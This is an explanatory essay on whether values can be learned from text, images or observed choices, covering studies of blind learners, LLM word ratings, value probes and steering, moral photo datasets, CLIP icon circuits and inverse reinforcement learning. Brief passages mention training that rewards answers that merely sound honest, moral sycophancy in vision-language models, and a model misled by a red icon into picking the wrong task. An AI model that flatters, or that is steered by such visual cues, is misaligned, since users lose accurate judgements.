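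In a reply to Kim and colleagues, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. A likely reason is that people rarely mention what everyone around them can see. Something similar may happen with values, since newspapers report frauds but not the many honest sales. A learner who relied on words alone could learn a lot about dishonesty but little about how common honesty is.

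Touch makes up for some of what blind people cannot see. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked people to represent words with silent gestures. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects they could not handle, but not for objects they could handle. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for birds and mammals than for places, such as a swamp and a bay.

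People can also know a fact without using it much. *Haptic Compensation* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Quizzes alone may therefore not show how well someone has learned a value. Someone who learned about fairness only from descriptions might answer every question about it correctly and still not think of it when dividing a cake.

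### Abstract words and weak language

Children learn abstract words later than concrete ones, which fits the view that abstract concepts depend on language. In *Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*, Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues (2022) filmed eight children playing with their mothers every two weeks from 12 to 24 months of age. The children's use of abstract words grew gradually, changing most between 12 and 15 months and between 22 and 24 months. Verbs for mental states come later. According to Gleitman and colleagues, children first use them properly at about two and a half and do not fully distinguish them from one another until about four.

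*What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?* describes a neural network model that learned abstract words later than concrete ones, even though it was given both equally often, alongside possible referents, and learned them in the same way. The model shows that abstract words can be learned later even when learners depend on language equally for both kinds of word. The paper cautions against concluding that children learn abstract concepts mainly by such association.

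Marta Ponari, Courtenay Norbury and Gabriella Vigliocco found that the abstract words people learn early tend to be emotionally charged, and that emotional charge helped schoolchildren recognise abstract words but not concrete ones. This fits the idea that children's first abstract words attach to feelings. "Cruel" may therefore be easier for a young child than "impartial".

If abstract concepts depend on language, people with weak language should find abstract words especially hard. The evidence is mixed. *Learning and Using Abstract Words* (Lorusso, Burigo and colleagues, 2017) compared people with Down syndrome, who have particular difficulty with language, with people with Williams syndrome, whose difficulties are more with space and vision. When telling a story, those with Down syndrome used a higher proportion of concrete words than those with Williams syndrome or typically developing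 people. Participants who used more abstract words also tended to understand syntax better. This fits the prediction, but the two syndromes differ in much more than language, and people may know abstract words that they don't use in a story.

Developmental language disorder provides a more direct test. Children with this condition have lasting language difficulties that neither hearing loss nor another known medical condition explains. *Processing Sentences with Literal versus Figurative Use of Verbs* notes that some theories, including dual coding, predict that children with language impairments will have particular trouble with abstract words. Ponari and colleagues tested this by asking children to recognise and define words. Those with the disorder did worse than their peers, but the gap was no greater for abstract words than for concrete ones.

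This is evidence against the idea that children get concrete concepts from perception and abstract ones from language. Language seems more likely to contribute to both. The result does not show that children could learn abstract concepts without language, because children with the disorder still hear people talk all day, though they may need to hear "unfair" explained more often than other children do.

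### A memory from before language

William James's 1892 paper *Thought Before Language: A Deaf-Mute's Recollections* includes the testimony of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf man who remembered having moral feelings before he learned any language. If he remembered correctly, a child can have some sense of right and wrong without anyone having put it into words.

D'Estrella could report these feelings only after he had acquired the language to describe them. By then he also knew how other people talked about guilt and wrongdoing, so he may have sincerely remembered a fear of getting caught as guilt. People often reinterpret their childhoods in light of what they learn later. James had no way to check, and one man's memories would be limited evidence even if they were accurate. Tests of whether late-signing deaf people understand false beliefs do not rely on childhood memories, but they do not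 measure moral feelings.

It is also hard to know whether a deaf child with no conventional language has any language. Gleitman and colleagues discuss "home signers", deaf children who make up their own gestures and order them consistently, so that a gesture's position indicates who did something and what they did it to. If d'Estrella had a system like this as a child, he already had some language in the period he remembered, before he learned a conventional one.

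## What models trained on text know about values

Blind people learn a lot about colour from words, but they can still hear, touch and feel pain. Text-only models learn only from words. If such a model sorts fair acts from unfair ones as people do, its training text must contain enough information to tell them apart. A child might still be unable to learn fairness from words alone, because models are trained on far more text than any person could read. According to *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

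### Rating words

Xu and colleagues had four models rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the instructions given to people for two earlier collections of ratings. Seven of the scales, such as how good or bad a thing is and how easily people can imagine it, referred to no particular sense or movement. The other 11 came from the Lancaster norms, with six for the senses, including interoception, and five for bodily action.

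GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4.

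On the scale for good and bad, the most relevant one here, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, so models can evidently learn people's verdicts very well from text. But a learner who knows that cruelty is bad may still not know which acts are cruel. On interoception, GPT-3.5 and PaLM both fell well short of the agreement between people. Their ratings matched people's well on which words name bad things, but less well on which words name things people feel in their bodies.

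All four models are now old, and newer ones lack some of these weaknesses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 more recent models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and five kinds of sensory experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The estimated ceiling, the correlation between one group of people and another, was 0.87. Qwen3 8B, a small text-only model, reached 0.81 on the sensory scales. Models still did poorly on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was only 0.12. Xu and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that people seldom describe their movements in writing and that a learner needs a body to know about them.

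Models can also learn to rate sensations without having them. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings, then compared which concepts the model and people treated as similar. For English concepts, the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model received no new images or sensations. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less. A close match shows that a model can predict what people report, which doesn't require having had the experiences.

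### What comes to mind

A rating scale mentions emotion or touch by name, so Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models mention without such cues. They asked each model to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, translated into English from a German study. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Another model then sorted the answers into four groups: things people experience through the senses or movement (hug), social situations (friends), feelings and other inner states (joy), and word associations (sun).

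The researchers ran each model through the list ten times. They then checked whether the nouns people associated with feelings were also the ones the model associated with feelings, and repeated this for the other three groups. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.375 with people, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The table compares four other models with people, and the figures for people in the last two columns are estimated ceilings.

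| | Feelings and inner states | Word associations | Correlation when listing | Correlation when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.9% | 39.6% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The models mentioned fewer feelings and more word associations than people did, and larger models did not match people any better. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people.

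In a second experiment, models gave five clues to help a partner guess a word. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37 for abstract words and 0.53 for concrete words, against a ceiling of 0.92 for both. The gap is therefore large for both kinds of word and wider for abstract ones, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that it is specific to abstract concepts.

Changing the prompt did not close the gap between models and people. When the researchers asked three leading models for 12 properties instead of four, feelings still came up at about half the human rate or less. Asking the models to recall moments when they had experienced the thing themselves made the match worse, perhaps because they have no such moments to recall. Training models to follow instructions seems to explain part of the gap. In the same format, Qwen3 8B's correlation with people was 0.45 before that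 training and 0.36 after it.

Some of the gap may also come from how the answers were sorted. In the second experiment, the sorting model matched the original human coders only 69% of the time. Those coders matched each other only 64% of the time, but the human ceiling does not involve a change of coder.

On the 93 words in both the rating test and the first listing test, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. They evidently contain a lot of information about which words people connect with feelings, but rarely output it unless prompted for it. Similarly, the blind participants could name the colours of fruits but did not use colour when sorting them.

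The contrast does not show that a model's concept of justice lacks something that people's concept has. The test records first associations, and someone who thinks of "court" before "anger" may judge a trial as well as someone who thinks of "anger" first. Listing more feelings would not show that a model had felt any of them. The experiments also did not test whether models can tell a just act from an unjust one, which recognising the value requires.

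### Whether images help

Many of the 21 models had learned from images as well as text, including the Claude models, GPT-5.4, the Gemini models and three vision versions of Qwen3. The two models that best matched people at listing properties, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, had learned only from text, so a lack of images cannot be the main cause of the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 with their vision versions, the closest comparison they could make. At both sizes, the text-only model matched people at least slightly better when listing properties. It also matched them better when rating properties, scoring 0.70 to the vision version's 0.52 in the larger pair. The models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training, so this is weak evidence that training on images does harm.

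Other comparisons suggest that training on images helps. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images.

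Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared two Llama models with their vision versions on written questions without images. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart. The larger one answered 85.5% correctly, against 78.8%. The advantage was greatest on questions with many concrete words. Seeing images in training probably would not by itself help this much with text-only questions, so other differences between the models may be partly responsible.

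The smaller benefit for abstract language agrees with a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues, which Chlapanis and colleagues cite. In that study, visual training brought models closer to human judgments about pairs of concrete words but helped little with abstract ones. If this holds in general, training on pictures will improve a model's concept of a cup more than its concept of honesty.

### Finding values in stories

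Ratings and lists don't test whether a model can recognise a value in a particular case. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It used ten values, including integrity, equality, cooperation and courage, and some less moral ones such as rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 about other things. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value.

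The researchers ran these explanations through six small models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. For each value, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the scores from the numbers inside the model. They then applied the probes while the models read stories or reasoned about decisions. A probe trained only on abstract explanations of integrity tended to respond more strongly to stories about integrity than to stories about the other nine values, and the same was true of decisions. The models therefore represent something common to abstract talk about a value and stories about it.

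Zhang and colleagues also steered the models by pushing their internal activity in the direction that a probe had identified. In one story, a critic finds a famous author's novel mediocre but gives it a glowing review, hoping for early access to other books. Qwen3 8B's answer was no when it was asked whether this had anything to do with integrity. After it was steered towards integrity, its answer was yes, with the explanation that the critic could be compromising their integrity. Some stories ended with a choice, such as keeping a promise to help a friend or staying at work for an important meeting. Steering a model towards a value made it more likely to choose the option that expressed that value, and steering it away made it less likely.

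Steering did not change whether models classified an abstract passage as being about a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the models. A simpler explanation is that the answers for the abstract passages were obvious, so steering was unlikely to change them. For the stories, the researchers had removed cases where the model was already nearly certain.

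A more serious limitation is that the probes detect only relevance to a value. An honest review and a corrupt one are both relevant to integrity, so a probe could respond equally to both. Some of the stories also name the value. In one, a scientist persists out of ego and not courage, and a steered model judged the story related to courage because it mentioned courage. Steering may sometimes do little more than make a model more likely to say that a word applies.

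All the material was text, most of it written by GPT-4o and the rest taken from public sources such as Wikipedia and CNN. A story's writer has already picked out what matters in it. For example, the story about the critic states that the critic found the book mediocre, which a video of somebody typing praise would not show. Success with such stories is good evidence that text can teach a model to connect descriptions of acts with the names of values, but weak evidence about whether the model could find the same values in a scene.

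### Form, reference and thought

Many philosophers and linguists would deny that these results show any grasp of values, because they doubt that words mean anything to a text-only model. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot learn meaning, even in principle. The paper defines meaning as the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate. When a child says "That's not fair," she may want a bigger slice or an apology, and the sentence alone does not settle which.

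If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only model cannot explain fairness as a person can. It can only produce sentences that readers take as an explanation. Their argument gives much less reason to doubt that a model can recognise and apply fairness, at least in writing, because patterns in text may be enough to sort written cases as people do. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text, whereas developers usually train today's assistants further, often on people's judgements of their answers.

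Coelho Mollo and Millière rely partly on this further training when they argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world. If they are right, it is no accident when a model's word "honest" refers to the same acts as ours, and we have more reason to expect it to do so in new cases. But reference may be harder for honesty than for coconuts. A rater can look up whether coconuts grow on palms, but she cannot see whether an answer matches the information inside the model. When she rewards answers for being honest, the training might therefore tie the word to whatever sounds honest.

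Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside four other senses of grounding. In one of them, which Cojocariu lists as communicative grounding, speakers adjust to each other until they share an understanding. This may be irrelevant, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, to whether "coconut" refers to coconuts, but it seems more important for fairness, because people work out what counts as fair partly by arguing about it. Training only on other people's arguments exposes a model to many of the results but gives it no practice at defending a position on what is fair. Assistants get some of that practice when they talk with users.

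Coelho Mollo and Millière state that they do not claim models understand language or know anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from showing that a model's states refer to the world if this is not evidence of understanding. We might gain quite a lot for recognising values, since a reliable link between a model's states and honest acts is useful even if the model understands nothing. The objection is stronger for explaining values, because a model whose word "fair" refers to fairness might still be unable to say why an unequal split was fair.

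Rhee (2026) suggests a weaker position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that language models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. Roughly, a model's word "honest" would refer to honesty because the model learned it from people who already used it to refer to honesty. People also learn many words this way, but they can usually connect some of their other words to things they have perceived.

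In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers says that a thinker with no body or senses could in principle have conscious thoughts, although its consciousness might be limited. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he calls such beings "pure thinkers". Their thoughts would get their content from how they connect with other thoughts in reasoning, and could still be true or false. These claims are about what is possible, so they do not show that any existing model thinks.

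If pure thinkers are possible, having no senses does not by itself rule out understanding a value well enough to explain it, though a pure thinker might not care about that value. People avoid cruelty in large part because it distresses them, but a thinker without feelings might still have goals that count against being cruel. The steering experiments show that something inside a model can influence its choices, but not that the model cares about the value when nobody is steering it.

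A pure thinker might also find honesty easier to understand than cruelty, although people rate "pain" and "harm" as much more concrete than "honest". It would have beliefs and could discover that some were false, so it would have much of what it needs to understand lying. But it would never have been in pain, and might know pain only as something other beings try to avoid.

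## Which values can be read from images

Unlike readers of the story about the corrupt critic, people looking at a photograph cannot read what anyone thinks. If they still agree on which photographs involve fairness or care, they must be relying on what the picture shows and what they already know. Several research groups have tried to predict people's moral reactions to photographs from the pictures alone.

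### A collection of moral photographs

These groups all used the collection described in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (2018). To build it, Crone, Bode and colleagues asked 476 people to search Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for pictures of moral concepts such as "theft", "generosity" and "people behaving morally". They then dropped pictures with restrictive licences, and other participants screened out cartoons, pictures of famous people and anything a viewer would have to read to understand. This left 2,941 photographs.

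Another 2,716 people rated the photographs from 1 to 5, giving about 820,000 ratings. One scale ran from immoral to moral. Five others came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On these, people rated how much a photograph made them think of a pair such as "fairness / cheating". A photograph of someone cheating could therefore score as high on the fairness scale as one of fair play.

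None of the scales measures honesty; the closest is the one for fairness and cheating. The search terms included "deception" and "untrustworthiness" but not "honesty". An earlier collection of 500 written descriptions, by Chadwick and colleagues, has categories for both honesty and dishonesty. The gap in the photographs probably comes from the choice of theory, so it is not evidence that honesty can't be photographed. But we can learn little about honesty from models trained on these ratings.

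Crone and colleagues think that some values are hard to photograph. A picture can easily show one person punching another, but to show adultery it has to convey that somebody is married to one person and sleeping with another. It is also hard to show in a still picture what people are thinking, or an intention, an act and its consequences all at once. Among the photographs of wrongdoing, far more were mainly about care or purity than about fairness, loyalty or authority. This may be partly because search engines handle abstract queries badly.

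Of the five foundations, raters agreed most about care and least about fairness. Individuals differed a lot on all five, but averages over about 35 people were reliable. The foundations also overlapped. Average ratings for care and fairness had a correlation of 0.58, so care ratings alone could account for about a third of the variation in fairness ratings. A model that detected only whether something morally charged was happening would therefore seem moderately good at detecting fairness.

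### What predicts the ratings

*Visual moral inference and communication* (Zhu, Ramezani and Xu, 2025) compares how well photographs and their captions predict people's ratings. The researchers used Microsoft software to caption each photograph. They then converted the photographs and captions into vectors with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. They fitted simple formulas to predict the ratings from either the photograph vectors or the caption vectors, and tested the formulas on photographs they had set aside.

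*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) measured how far people agree about such pictures. For each of 200 pictures, three annotators judged which foundations it involved. The table combines the two studies. The first two columns of figures show how much of the variation in ratings the formulas explained, where 1 means all of it. The last column shows how far annotators agreed, where 1 means always and 0 means no more than by chance.

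| Foundation | Best prediction from captions | Prediction from images | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Purity | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Images predicted the ratings better than captions did for every foundation and for the scale from immoral to moral. For fairness, predictions from the best captions were hardly more accurate than predictions from the care ratings alone would have been. Zhu and colleagues conclude that text derived from images cannot capture people's finer moral reactions to them. This may be true of short automatic captions. A caption that mentions only a soldier hugging a child leaves out their facial expressions, which a person with more space could describe.

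Fairness scored low in every column. The formulas predicted it about as poorly as purity, though annotators agreed much more about purity. The agreement figure for fairness has a wide margin of error (0.145), but Crone and colleagues found the same gap between care and fairness with far more raters. One likely reason is that the events that make a division fair often happened before the photograph.

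Authority was the easiest foundation for Zhu and colleagues' model to predict, even though annotators often disagreed about it. Caption words such as "soldier", "police" and "saluting" predicted authority ratings, so uniforms may explain much of this success. Referees seem to play a similar role for fairness. In photographs from the *New York Times*, the model scored sports pictures higher for fairness than those about health, business, science or technology, and many of the sports pictures showed referees. A referee's presence helps predict that viewers will think about fairness, but it doesn't show whether the match was fair.

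Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, set a harder task. They split each moral foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as fairness and cheating, and trained an image network to choose among the ten categories. It chose the category most raters had favoured for 27.4% of 589 new photographs. A simpler model, given only a list of the objects that a standard network detected in each photograph, did so for 23.6%, or about 22 fewer photographs. The image network may therefore have relied heavily on which objects were present.

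Thirty people also judged 120 of the photographs in a brain scanner. The researchers could use activity in the occipital lobe, the part of the brain most involved in vision, to tell any two of the ten categories apart better than chance. They could also partly predict the network's responses from the brain activity. The average correlation was 0.19. It was highest for cheating (0.25) and fairness (0.24) and lowest for authority (0.08).

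These results don't show that people see fairness as directly as they see colour, because the visual areas would respond differently to any two sets of photographs that showed different kinds of objects, whether or not the viewer had moral concepts. The people in the scanner did have moral concepts, and their task was to make moral judgements.

### Predicting a value without being able to teach it

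All three studies depend on people who have language. The people who collected the photographs started from written concepts, and the raters read a detailed description of each scale before using it. CLIP had learned from images with text. MoralNet started from AlexNet, which had already learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and then learned from the raters' ratings. The images used to train networks like AlexNet came with categories that people had chosen, so they do not count as non-linguistic data, although Lauer and colleagues describe such networks as trained exclusively on images.

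The results therefore show that features of photographs correlate with people's judgements, but not that a learner could get the concept of fairness from the photographs alone. A learner can discover from the ratings that referees are associated with fairness, but without them it has no more reason to group the photographs by referees than by grass, crowds or striped shirts.

A model can predict feelings that it doesn't have. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found that vision models could predict very accurately how people would feel about what they were looking at. The models had no bodies and, according to the paper, no conscious thoughts. A model can likewise predict that a photograph will remind people of cruelty without understanding what is bad about cruelty.

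Condez and colleagues came closest to testing whether the ratings are necessary. They trained CLIP further on 15,000 pictures with captions, many of them morally charged. Some versions also learned from moral labels, which came from the rated photographs or from a classifier trained on those photographs. The researchers then tested whether each version, given a picture, ranked others with the same moral labels near the top. The original CLIP scored 42%, where 100% would be a perfect ranking. Training on the pictures and captions alone raised this to only 43%. Adding the labels raised it to 66%, and to 72% in the best version.

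In one example, Condez and colleagues gave the models a black-and-white photograph of a handshake. CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while the version with moral labels returned pictures of people talking, people working together and somebody with a dog. The researchers take their results as strong evidence that models need explicit guidance to understand morality.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The test used the same kind of labels that the successful versions had been trained on, which gave them a large advantage. The other versions might also have learned more from a bigger or different set of pictures. And a label in this experiment is only a mark that sorts pictures, so a parent's stern look might sort cases for a child in the same way. Still, the result fits the idea that labels help a learner group cases it would not otherwise have put together.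 The original CLIP could presumably detect that two people were shaking hands, but nothing in its training made this more important than the lack of colour.

A fairer test would train a model on pictures or video without words, let it form its own groups, and only then check whether any of them matched a value. The existing moral datasets are poorly suited to this. For the *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) collected 69 videos of wrongdoing. Videos can show events in order, but the researchers used written examples and definitions to decide what to look for. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes Moralise, a benchmark for vision-language models in which every picture is labeled by whether it shows something morally wrong.

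### Fire for anger

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an image model gets from colours and shapes to an abstract word through concrete stand-ins. For example, a model may recognise "angry" in an icon because it detects fire and an upset face. The paper calls this metonymic grounding, after metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely connected with it.

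They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and had a language model list what was visible in each icon. CLIP's first choice of word was right for 74.3% of the icons they tested. To find out how CLIP chose the words, they trained a set of networks to imitate the calculations in each of its layers, using features that are mostly inactive for any given picture. Having few features active at once made it easier to work out what each one responded to. They then traced backwards from CLIP's final answer to find which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had contributed to those.

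Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects became relatively more important in later ones. If an icon contained the word itself, CLIP tended to identify the icon by reading the word instead.

A feature can be active without influencing the answer, so Ding and colleagues also added strong noise to features that carried half of the traced contribution. The probability of the right word fell about sevenfold. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features from elsewhere in the network had almost no effect.

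In a second experiment, they kept the traced features and disrupted the rest, which left CLIP almost unable to recognise the concept. When they restored the most active 4% of the other features, CLIP's score for the right word returned to 98% of the original. When they used randomly chosen features in place of the traced ones, the score stayed below 25%. CLIP evidently needs the traced features to recognise the concept, but they aren't enough on their own.

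To test whether CLIP learned these stand-ins from its captions, Ding and colleagues checked whether the most important stand-ins for a word were also those that appeared with it most often in captions. The correlation was only about 0.07, and they conclude that the links come from how the model organises visual information. But CLIP could still learn a link from a picture and its caption together, for example when the picture shows a cartoon character with flames around his head and the caption describes him as angry without mentioning the flames.

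DINO, an image model trained without any text, is a better comparison. Ding and colleagues found similar patterns in its layers, although DINO relied much less on written words in the icons. This suggests that a model can detect useful stand-ins for values without being trained on captions.

DINO does not process text, so the researchers had to define "angry" in terms of its image features. In one version, they averaged DINO's vectors for the icons that people had labelled "angry" and measured how close a new icon's vector was to that average. In the other, they built the target from the features most associated with the word. Because people supplied the category in both versions, the comparison does not show that DINO would have grouped the angry icons together on its own.

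The choice of words also limits what we can learn about values from the study. Ding and colleagues needed words with recognisable icons, so they kept only abstract words that people rate as easy to picture. "Chemistry" qualified because test tubes can represent it, while "truth" did not. As a result, they found stand-ins only for concepts that were likely to have them. The study doesn't show whether or how a model could recognise "truth", which is much closer to honesty than "angry" is.

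### Whether scales can ground justice

A pair of scales is a familiar symbol of justice. Crone and colleagues included a photograph of the scales of justice in every batch of pictures to give raters a common context. Ding and colleagues used a language model to label their icons, and their instructions to it gave a pair of scales as an example of an icon for "equality".

Scales have something in common with fairness. The pans are level when they hold equal weights, and a child who has played with scales can see and feel this. But a picture of scales does not show whether they stand for a court or a grocer's shop. The child would probably just think of weighing things until somebody told her what the symbol means, and then she might see why it fits.

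An upset face is a better stand-in for anger because it is part of being angry. A learner could find out by watching people that those with such faces tend to shout or hit, even if nobody ever used the word "angry". Fire is somewhere in between. People may connect it with anger because they feel hot when they are angry, but an image model has never felt hot. Ding and colleagues traced one route in which features for "snowflake" and "white" led to "merry". This link presumably comes from Christmas cards and would make little sense to someone who had never seen one.

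A model that has only learned to answer "justice" when it sees scales has learned the convention of using scales to stand for justice. This is like adding one picture to Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary when the picture is itself a symbol that somebody has to explain. The problem remains even if all the pictures agree. *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (2024) gives "allegiance" as an example of a concept whose images can look very similar without being informative.

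Ding and colleagues asked annotators how 300 of the stand-ins were related to the words they led to. Where most annotators agreed, 45.6% of the stand-ins were cues from the same thing, event or situation, 21.3% named the concept or a type of it, and only 7.7% worked by convention or comparison. The last figure may be too low, because people may not notice conventions that they share. For example, a gavel seems like a natural part of a trial to people who have watched American courtroom dramas, but English judges do not use one.

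Stand-ins can also mislead a model. In an example that Ding and colleagues constructed, a vision-language model had to pick the most urgent task from a list on a screen. It correctly chose to fix a security flaw. When they put a red icon beside a different task, tidying up old code, the model chose the tidying instead, even though its reasoning mentioned that the flaw was critical.

Tests could separate grounding from convention by changing the symbols. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate pictures of abstract concepts, notes that cultures depict such concepts differently, and Ding and colleagues call for tests across cultures and with natural photographs. For fairness, the pictures could show two children with equal slices of cake, or one child with most of the cake and another watching. A model that knew only that scales symbolize fairness would have no basis for judging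 these pictures.

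## What watching behaviour reveals about values, and what it leaves open

A photograph of two children with unequal slices of cake doesn't show who cut the cake, or whether the child with the larger slice asked for it. Someone who watched the children share food for a month would see many choices, which are evidence of what the children want. Computer scientists and economists have worked out in some detail how much an observer can learn from choices alone.

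### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice wants a coffee, which she can get from a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The observer first lists the states (the places Alice might be), the actions she can take in each, and where each action leads. The observer then needs candidate reward functions. Suppose there are only two: either the bakery is worth 2 to Alice and the restaurant 1, or the other way round.

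The observer also needs a theory of how Alice turns rewards into actions. The usual one is that she is noisily rational, meaning she tends to choose the best option but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them less often when they would lose her more reward. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the total reward she can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less, and σ is the amount of noise. If σ is 1 and we ignore the walk, an Alice who prefers the bakery goes there 73% of the time.

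Bayes' rule then says how to update on what she does:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

An observer who starts out undecided should be 73% confident that Alice prefers the bakery after seeing her go there once, and 95% confident after three visits in a row.

The method works well for some everyday preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without their having to state these preferences. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

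### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the method and identified its main problem, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the extreme case, in which a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good and so fits anything a person does. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

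Assuming noisy rationality also helps with the zero reward. If Alice didn't care where she got her coffee, she would choose at random and go to the bakery three times in a row only 12.5% of the time, compared with 39% if she preferred the bakery.

But other rewards are harder to rule out. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always fit behaviour perfectly by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Imagine a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheated customers don't come back. Using this formula, we would conclude that she values giving correct change for its own sake. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when a customer wouldn't come back anyway, such as a tourist leaving town tomorrow.

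The obvious remedy is to watch her serve tourists. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for noisily rational agents, two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's preferences. Watching a patient agent and an impatient one with the same reward is also enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a few. But a child can't arrange for tourists to visit the shop, and the shopkeeper may behave differently if she notices somebody watching.

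If observers can't watch behaviour in more environments, they have to make assumptions instead. Rawat and Rust discuss the assumption that we already know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. If this is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict behaviour incorrectly in new situations. Choices alone also don't reveal both what people want and what they believe, so observers commonly assume that people's beliefs about the results of their actions are correct. One study of professional tennis players instead assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their choices to work out what they believed about where to serve.

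### A reward and its opposite

All these remedies assume that people are roughly good at getting what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

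For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we give this planner the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A neighbour who wants you to do well and is good at helping behaves exactly like one who wants you to suffer and is perfectly bad at causing it. Watching the neighbour in more environments doesn't help, because the two behave identically in all of them.

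By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the perverse neighbour is hardly more complicated than the kind one, although most people would call the second explanation absurdly complicated. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and the perverse neighbour adds only a couple of minus signs to that program. Some silly explanations are even simpler than the true one, such as a reward for doing whatever the person in fact does. A realistic explanation needs a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this last point informally and call it a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

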